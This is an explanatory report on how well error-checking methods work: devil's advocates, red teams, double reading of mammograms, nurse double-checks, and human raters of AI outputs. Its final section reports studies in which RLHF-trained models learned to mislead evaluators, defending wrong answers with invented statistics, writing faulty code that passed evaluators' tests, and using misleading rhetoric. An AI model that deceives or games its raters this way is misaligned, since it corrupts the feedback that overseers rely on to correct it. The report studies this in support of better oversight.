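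The third possible weakness is that a devil's advocate may know nothing that the others don't. The pilot experiment suggests that disagreement can still help in that case. The students who favoured candidate C had no more facts than their colleagues, and disagreement seemed to help even when every first choice was wrong. The group members already had the facts they needed between them, and arguing brought those facts out. An opponent is much less likely to help when nobody present has the relevant knowledge. The engineers in Braz and colleagues' experiment who didn't know that MD5 was an outdated way to protect passwords would not have learned it by debating one another.

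Scripted experiments also leave out one of the main reasons for assigning a devil's advocate, which is that someone with a real doubt may raise it only if opposing the group is their job. Nemeth's dissenters always spoke up because they had a script to type. In an ordinary meeting without a devil's advocate, often nobody objects, so comparing the role with no opponent is more relevant to a manager than comparing it with a sincere one.

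### A devil's advocate for intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies considered a permanent devil's advocate after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. On the day the war began, the CIA judged in a bulletin that neither side appeared bent on starting hostilities. Marchio (2023) reports in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* that William Colby, then head of the CIA, wanted analysis to include an automatic challenge to the consensus. His staff tried out a devil's advocate three times and interviewed senior officials about making the job permanent.

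Most of the officials opposed the idea. Some said that the role pushes a person towards increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is an act. Another asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that nobody had grounds to think correct. George Carver, who oversaw the officers in charge of the main estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. These objections fit the arithmetic of the committee that hears an objection to every proposal, because a president who receives a warning with every estimate can't use the warnings to decide which estimate to distrust.

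In February 1975, Colby's staff recommended a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. This would reserve the objections for cases in which even a small chance of error was worth investigating, though it would not make them more likely to be right. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

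The following year, the agencies tried outside opponents in what became known as the Team A/Team B experiment. Three exercises on Soviet military power each set an A team of government analysts against a B team of outsiders. The B teams on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively with their counterparts. The third B team, on Soviet objectives, wrote a long polemic against the official analysts, which soon leaked to the press. Its members seem to have believed what they argued. Richards Heuer, a writer on intelligence methods, remembered the affair as entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries. Sincere opposition can therefore go wrong too, and it may have done so here because the third team had the broadest question, which the evidence could do least to settle.

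Later assessments of devil's advocacy were more favorable but no more precise. A CIA study in 1977 called one use of it "very useful", and a review panel in 1982 recommended further trials despite what it called a mixed record. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA set up a Red Cell to produce unconventional analyses, and the Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate position. Marchio counts both as successes, but his evidence consists of officials' opinions and decisions. He does not count how often a challenge was right or how often it cast doubt on a sound estimate.

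### A red team for a research paper

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one group attacks and another defends. FORRT's *Red Teams* defines a research red team as a group of designated critics who look for errors in a project, often for pay. Unlike a devil's advocate, these critics don't have to oppose the paper's conclusion, and they report problems they believe are real.

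*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a trial of the idea on a finished psychology manuscript by Nicholas Coles and three colleagues. According to Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, the study examined whether smiling makes people happier because of the smile itself or because someone has told them it will. A major journal had already rejected the manuscript as not interesting enough.

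Twenty-two people volunteered to criticise it. The organisers drew five of them at random, each covering a different area: the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, whether the code reproduced the results, and a wildcard. Each was paid $200 and had three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. Each error they found also earned a donation to charity, from $10 for a minor problem to $100 for one that might invalidate a conclusion. Ruben Arslan, who later helped to launch the ERROR project, was the neutral arbiter who decided which reports counted.

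The team filed 107 reports, from which Arslan identified 18 separate critical issues. Five were major. Two of those were limitations of the study's key manipulation that the authors had not known about. The other three were a flawed calculation of how many participants the study needed, a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample. Payments and donations came to $1,660, or about $330 per major error. This total excludes the time Arslan and the authors spent on the 107 reports, most of which were duplicates or not critical.

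Coles and his colleagues held back the manuscript and began a new study to deal with some of the problems. Their decision is better evidence than a list of comments, because they had been ready to submit and took the criticism seriously enough to delay publication. The arbiter also made it harder for critics to profit from false alarms and for authors to dismiss valid complaints.

The trial does not show that the adversarial role produced these findings. Five people checked the paper, whereas a journal might use two or three. They came from different specialities, had the data and code, and were paid. They told the organisers that the donations were not a strong motivator and that they enjoyed finding errors for decent pay. Nobody sent the same manuscript to five ordinary reviewers with the same access and fee, and the number of errors the team missed is unknown. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude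 only that a red team is feasible.

Authors with something to hide may turn down a red team that needs their consent, just as they may turn down ERROR. Concern for colleagues can also keep papers from being checked. Jan Wessel, who let ERROR check one of his papers, says in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he insisted on one he had written alone, so that no former student would suffer if it contained a massive error.

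The timing of the criticism may have mattered as much as who gave it. Authors can correct a wrongly reported test in minutes, but they can't repair a weak manipulation once they have collected the data. Lakens and Tiokhin would have preferred the team to criticise each step from the start, but they chose a finished manuscript because following a whole study would have taken too long. Coles and his colleagues might have needed only one study if the critics had seen the design before data collection.

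## Does a second independent reviewer catch more?

Five people checked the psychology manuscript in the red-team trial, and their number may partly explain their success. Adding a checker is perhaps the most obvious way to find more errors, since nobody has to work differently. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and many hospitals have two nurses check a dose before giving it.

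If each reviewer finds an error with probability p and they work independently, both miss it with probability (1 − p)². The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)²

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of catching any given error, two reviewers would catch 51% of errors on average. A third would raise this to 66% and a fourth to 76%, so each additional reviewer adds less than the one before.

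A second reviewer is independent, in the strict sense used here, only if they are as likely to find an error that the first one missed as an error that the first one found. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of the easier half of a paper's errors, and no reviewer has the knowledge needed to find the other half. Each reviewer finds 30% overall, but a pair finds only 42%, and even a hundred reviewers can't find more than 50%. Their results are correlated even though they didn't copy from each other. Engineers call a weakness that makes every backup fail at once a common-mode problem, and *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) lists it first among Scott Sagan's reasons why extra safeguards can leave a system less secure.

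If ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' results, the pair finds

p + (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p)

If each reviewer catches 30% of errors and the correlation between their detections is 0.5, the two together catch about 41%, so the second reviewer adds half as much as an independent one would.

Reviewers may also try less hard when they know somebody else is checking. If one careful reviewer finds 30% of errors, two independent reviewers together find fewer once each one's own rate drops below about 16%. If the two reviewers' detections have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to about 22%.

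### False alarms add up too

A second checker also raises false alarms, and how many are kept depends on how the two checkers combine their reports. Suppose 100 items include 10 errors, and each checker independently flags 30% of the errors and 10% of the correct items.

| Who reports what | Errors found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
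| Two checkers, anything either one flags | 5.1 | 17.1 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Two checkers, only what both flag | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.83 |
| Two checkers, and a third who settles disagreements | 4.3 | 4.1 | 1.50 | 0.94 |

Two checkers catch more errors mostly because reporting whatever either one flags lowers the threshold for reporting. A single checker who flagged more readily, until they raised the same 17 false alarms as the pair, would find about 4.5 errors. The second person therefore accounts for only about 0.6 of the pair's 2.1 extra errors.

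The last row shows the results if the third checker, or arbiter, judges 80% of the disputed items correctly. The team then finds more errors than one checker and raises less than half as many false alarms. The arbiter judges only about 20 of the 100 items, which leaves time to check each one carefully.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening has produced the most data on second readers. A radiologist who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for further tests, which usually find no cancer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 examinations, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's conclusions.

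| | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 2,928 | 616 | 2,312 |
| Added by the second | 612 | 82 | 530 |
| Total | 3,540 | 698 | 2,842 |

The second radiologist raised the number of cancers found by 13%. The study reports that 21.0% of recalls led to a cancer with one reader and 19.7% with two, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 13% of the recalls added by the second radiologist led to a cancer. Each additional cancer came with about six and a half false alarms, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first radiologist found. We would expect this if the first radiologist had already picked out the clearest cases.

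Discussing disagreements can keep false alarms down. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, which paired eight radiologists in every combination, double reading with a consensus discussion would have raised the share of women referred for tests from 1.24% to 1.36%. The 148 extra referrals included 37 cancers, or one in four, and the discussion dismissed only one cancer that the first reader had suspected. But these radiologists referred far fewer women to begin with than those in the other study, so the discussion may not explain the whole difference between the two.

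Sensitivity in the consensus study rose from 63.9% to 68.6%. It would have reached 87% if the two readers' errors were independent, and by the formula above, the smaller gain implies a correlation of about 0.8. Much of this correlation probably comes from cancers that nobody could have found. Sensitivity also counts interval cancers, which are found between screenings, and *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that only 20% to 25% of these are visible on the earlier mammogram, even to reviewers who know about the cancer.

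### An AI system as the other reader

Radiologists are scarce, so screening programmes have tried replacing some of the second readings with software. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* summarises a 2008 study by Gilbert and colleagues of an older generation of this software. One reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06, but the single reader recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

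The best recent evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women in the control group had standard double reading. In the other group, an AI system sorted the examinations by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, all with the system's help.

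*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that among the trial's 105,915 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists did 44% less reading with AI. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of what screening missed, and HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no worse. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from a lower threshold.

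In MASAI, the riskiest examinations still had two human readers, so it doesn't show that a second one is useless. It also can't separate the effect of sorting examinations from the effect of the system's help in reading them. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested replacing a radiologist with AI more directly, by comparing combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations and found no difference on average in cancers detected or women recalled.

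An AI reader could add more than its individual accuracy suggests if it misses different cancers than radiologists do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which by definition the human readers had not caught. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. But when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, the images differed enough that its threshold needed recalibrating.

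### Nurses who check each other's doses

The evidence from hospital wards is much less favourable, partly because the second check is seldom independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an independent check as one in which the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information, such as the name of the drug, and the second may simply confirm it.

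Johanna Westbrook, a professor at Macquarie University, led a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Westbrook (2026) reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of these doses. Nurses carried out a truly independent check for about 1% and shared information in 93% of checks. The researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Where policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that got one and 71 per 100 doses that didn't.

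That comparison is imprecise because nurses skipped or cut short the required check for only 231 doses. The odds ratio for an error was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so primed checks might still prevent a fair number of errors. Westbrook also cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, errors and deaths did not increase.

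Earlier research can't settle whether a second independent reviewer catches more errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, but only three were of good quality. One of those linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

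Westbrook's group later tested independent checks in a simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors. Each pair of nurses did both independent and single checks, and found 78% of the errors with independent checks and 66% with single checks. If one nurse's misses had been unrelated to the other's, two nurses who each catch 66% would together have caught about 89%.

Westbrook's article presents this trial less favourably, emphasising that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's performance as the first checker, not what the pair caught between them. The article also reports that the benefit depended on experience. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, detection rose from 63% with single checks to 83% with independent ones. Among less experienced nurses, it fell from 73% to 67%, though that fall could be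 due to chance.

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The case against primed checks is strong, since they take up hundreds of nursing hours a day in a large hospital for little benefit. The case against independent checks is weaker, and the main objection is practical. They added about five minutes per set of medicines in the simulation, and nurses said they weren't feasible on a busy ward.

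Independent checking also did better in a study outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

### Does the other checker relax?

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments, modelled on mammography, that tested for it. People searched noisy, blurred images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. They had to sharpen each image bit by bit with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of it they inspected and for how long. Only a tenth of the images contained a target.

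In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were working in pairs whose members could not see each other's marks. Cymek found no loafing. People working alone found 3.6 of the nine targets in each block of images, while pairs found 6.4 between them. Over the whole experiment, pairs found about 11 more targets and raised only 1.4 more false alarms.

Cymek points out that the pairs found 71% of targets, more than the 64% or so predicted for two independent people working alone. They did so because team members also did slightly better individually than people working alone, finding 4.5 and 4.1 targets, though this could be chance. Two independent people with those scores would find about 73%, so the pairs' misses were close to independent, unlike those of the radiologists, probably because every target was findable. But pairs also spent almost twice as long on each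 image as one person did, and the experiment can't show whether one person with twice the time would have done as well.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks, which were all correct but stopped appearing in the last block. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. They raised 0.4 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In the last block, they found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, compared with 3.2 for people working alone. Seeing a reliable partner's marks seems to have made second inspectors reluctant to add their own, but it didn't clearly make them miss more targets.

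Loafing was more serious when people had several tasks at once. In Cymek's earlier study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated process alongside other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

Loafing can also affect people who check documents. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable.

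Reviewers can spend as long on a check but put in less effort. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected them. The robot's marks were correct for three blocks but left out five defects in the fourth. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone, although both groups searched for as long and uncovered as much of the boards. The researchers suggest that students working with the robot looked at the boards without really taking in what they saw.

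The evidence for this effect is weak, since the reported z-score of −1.83 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. If the effect is real, relying on the robot more than doubled the number of defects that both checkers missed, from 0.8 to 1.7. The robot and a student together would still have found far more than a student alone, because the robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects and a student alone caught about 80%.

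### Meeting or working apart

Reviewers may find new faults at the meeting that ends a software inspection. In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues describe conflicting results from AT&T. In 20 design inspections, only about 5% of the faults were first found at the meeting, compared with 33% in more than 100 code inspections.

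Interviews with developers suggested an explanation. Some searched for faults before the meeting, while others read the code only to get familiar with it and left the searching until later. Where the researchers had detailed notes, only 30% of the faults discovered at meetings came from a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others simply because they had a second chance to look.

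McCarthy and colleagues therefore tested whether reviewers would make better use of that second chance alone. Their 21 graduate students worked in teams of three on the same two specifications that Porter and colleagues had used to compare checklists with scenarios. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. Averaging the team results for each specification gives these figures:

| Share of known faults found | Water-level system | Cruise control |
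|---|---|---|
| Search alone twice | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Read to prepare, then search in a meeting | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |

The paper's overall averages of 46%, 23% and 19% exaggerate the advantage of working apart, because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the water-level specification, in which every method found more faults. Working apart still did best on both specifications, but several of these figures come from a single team, and McCarthy and colleagues say they need more data to draw firm conclusions.

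The experiment also counted only real faults. Merging separate lists keeps everyone's false alarms, whereas a team can discard them in a meeting. Meetings can also lose real faults, but when members had first searched alone, teams left only about 5% of the faults their members had found off the final list.

This result does not contradict the airline-pilot experiment, in which discussion helped groups whose members each held facts the others lacked. Each software reviewer had the whole document and could find most faults alone.

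### When a second reviewer is worth adding

Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has finished prevents the second reviewer from simply confirming it. Cymek describes earlier experiments on checking chemical products in which second checkers checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. The gain from hiding verdicts may be small when checkers have only one task. In the last block of the two image-search experiments, pairs found 70% of the targets when marks were hidden and 67% when they were visible.

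Reviewers with different knowledge are less likely to miss the same errors. In the consensus study of mammograms, two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. For a journal, this suggests pairing a specialist in the subject with a statistician instead of choosing two similar specialists. The trial at *Medicina Clínica* also supports this, since an extra statistical reviewer improved papers more than a checklist did. Assigning each reviewer a different class of fault, as the software scenarios did, also reduces duplicated effort, but it leaves fewer people looking for any one fault.

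Checkers also need to know that someone will look at their individual results. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people working in pairs who expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment each found about as many failures as people working alone, and together each pair did better than one person. An employer can create this expectation by recording each checker's findings separately and occasionally planting errors to see who catches them.

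Someone also has to settle disagreements between the reviewers. If errors are easy to verify, such as a total that doesn't add up, an editor can check whatever either reviewer reports. If checking takes a lot of work, an arbiter can save much of it. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed the cases of 815 women on whom two readers at one screening unit had disagreed. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women for further tests and cleared the other 503. Of those recalled, 40 had cancer. Some of the 503 may have been cleared wrongly. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which women cleared by a consensus meeting went on to have more interval cancers than women whom both readers had cleared from the start.

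## Do these measures work on people who rate AI outputs?

AI companies train their systems on raters' verdicts, so a rater who misses an error in an AI system's answer may make similar errors more common, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour doesn't make the next one harder to see.

Developers usually train models on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve an answer because they overlooked an error in it, the reward model learns to score similar answers highly, and training makes them more common. Errors that raters catch become rarer, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones raters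 don't notice.

### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks. In the first, a small language model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, with the story in front of them. In the second, a model wrote short programs, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

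The researchers tried two reward models on the stories. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
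|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier judges of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although hardly any more of the answers were correct. In the first row, their accuracy was below chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. They also earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 on a story question). The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

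Later work casts doubt on how the model came to do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories very short. For 86% to 88% of the questions, this left the model with too little information to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

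Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that many developers' training software shortens texts in this way. They also said that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper mentioned neither choice. The study is still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers when the arguments for them improve, even when they earn more for being right, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such arguments.

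*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a test set in a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### One rater, several raters and an AI rater

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied fact-checking, a common rating task, under fairly realistic conditions. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. People recruited online used web searches to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three specially trained raters had already judged every sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

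Single raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right for 80.6% of the sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%). If five such raters made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Extra raters helped less than that because they shared many of their mistakes, as pairs of radiologists do.

These figures weight missed errors and false alarms equally, so they don't show whether raters have become better at distinguishing errors from correct outputs or have only changed how readily they report errors.

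The team also built an AI rater that searched the web and judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI rater raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

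That gain amounts to about 30 sentences, and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences. The AI rater was also based on a 2024 model, and people would probably outperform a current one on fewer sentences.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI system can also help a human rater. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers expect a system's explanations to help people spot its wrong answers. But explanations may also make those answers more persuasive. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

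Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each on a separate group of about 72 raters, while a tenth group worked without help. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI rater was right | AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
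| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is calculated from the others in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly improved. They over-relied on the AI, even when they also saw its confidence score. Raters who saw a verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also over-relied on the AI. For those who saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong could have been chance. Neither search results without selected quotations nor a pair of opposing AI arguments made a clear difference.

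Only the quotations helped raters when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. This is probably because a rater can use a relevant quotation even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for over-reliance. This kind of help was the only one of the nine to improve overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). Even if none of the nine worked, the chance of at least one p-value that low could be nearly one in five.

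The team then collected more ratings from people aided by the quotations and combined them with the AI rater's verdicts on the easier sentences. This combination was 91.3% accurate, two percentage points better than the same combination with unaided raters. But many of the aided raters had taken part before, and the unaided ratings came from the first experiment. When the researchers later tested both groups in the same round, the combination reached 90.5% with aided raters and 90.3% with unaided raters. Practice may therefore explain most of the two-point gain.

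### Arguments for both answers

Reading the case for each side might help a rater catch errors, as an assigned opponent is meant to help a group. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this on 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone, then questioned an AI chatbot before giving a final answer. The chatbot had got three of each person's four questions right when asked them directly beforehand. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each possible answer before questioning the chatbot.

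Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after the conversation. But people who simply accepted the chatbot's original answers would have scored 75%.

Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who read both did significantly better on the question the chatbot had got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions it had got right. If accuracy on those questions didn't change, the four-point difference overall would mean a gain of about 16 points on the question it had got wrong. That would be a substantial improvement in error detection, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

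However, participants who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their answers on average, because they trusted the chatbot less and it was usually right.

Across both groups, participants rejected the chatbot's original answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where it was wrong and in about 18% of the cases where it was right. This gives a d' of about 0.6, which is poor discrimination. Even that figure is partly due to luck. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had got it to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a system that makes the same mistake consistently.

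### Lists of points to check

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and a kind of checklist. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an AI answer with an argument for it, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. They knew that the AI answers were usually, but not always, right.

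Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to check. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The list suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words that differed. One means "cry" and the other "scream".

The list didn't help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 74% correctly. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% compared with 74%).

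The quality of the lists may explain this. Experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Participants could also ignore any point, much as peer reviewers could ignore an e-mailed reminder. The study therefore provides little evidence about well-written checklists that require an answer to every item.

More worryingly, the online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who looks up three of them and finds them correct may conclude that the answer is correct too.

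After about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every AI answer, 75% of which were right. A separate group of ten people who researched without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have held people back, but the group is too small to show this.

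### Rubrics, agreement and planted errors

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the qualities a rater should judge. Employers often assess a rubric by how closely raters agree when they use it, which is easy to measure without knowing the right answers. But raters can agree because they all make the same mistake.

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten rubric criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each criterion, rated their agreement with it, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors.

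The experts' agreement rose from only 0.38 before they saw the AI's scores to 0.50 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But anything that pulls everyone towards the same score will raise agreement. If all 12 experts had copied the AI, they would have agreed perfectly and caught none of the planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the unaltered scores that were about right. They had some ability to spot bad scores (d' of about 1.1) but were reluctant to object (c of about 0.7). They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, and were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

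Ordinary raters may do worse than these experts, who had already scored each video themselves and so could see at once that the AI's score was far from their own. Scoring first may also have made the experts harder to sway, since they changed only about a fifth of their scores after seeing a planted error.

On scores without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's judgments. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, and the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points if the reference comes only from the experts' original scores. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement could come from scoring them a second time.

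Everyone in the study used the same rubric, so the study can't show whether the rubric helped. One example suggests, though, that a general rubric item, like a general item on a security checklist, doesn't supply knowledge the rater lacks. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied in an early stage of cell division, when it is actually copied before division begins. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, even though the rubric had an item on factual accuracy. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge the explanation.

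### Paying raters to be right

Jain and colleagues tested an accuracy bonus with new groups of raters, who earned an extra hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right. Among unaided raters, accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The bonus seemed to help on the sentences that the AI rater had got wrong, which people also found harder. Unaided raters judged 67.1% of these correctly with the bonus and 61.4% without it. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. The averages imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell by about a percentage point.

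Raters took longer when they could earn the bonus but got only slightly more sentences right, so extra effort may not help much with judging difficult sentences. The 80% target may also have discouraged some raters, since it was well above the average rater's accuracy on these sentences.

The bonus did not fix over-reliance on the AI. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues note that this conflicts with Vasconcelos and colleagues' earlier finding that higher pay reduced over-reliance.

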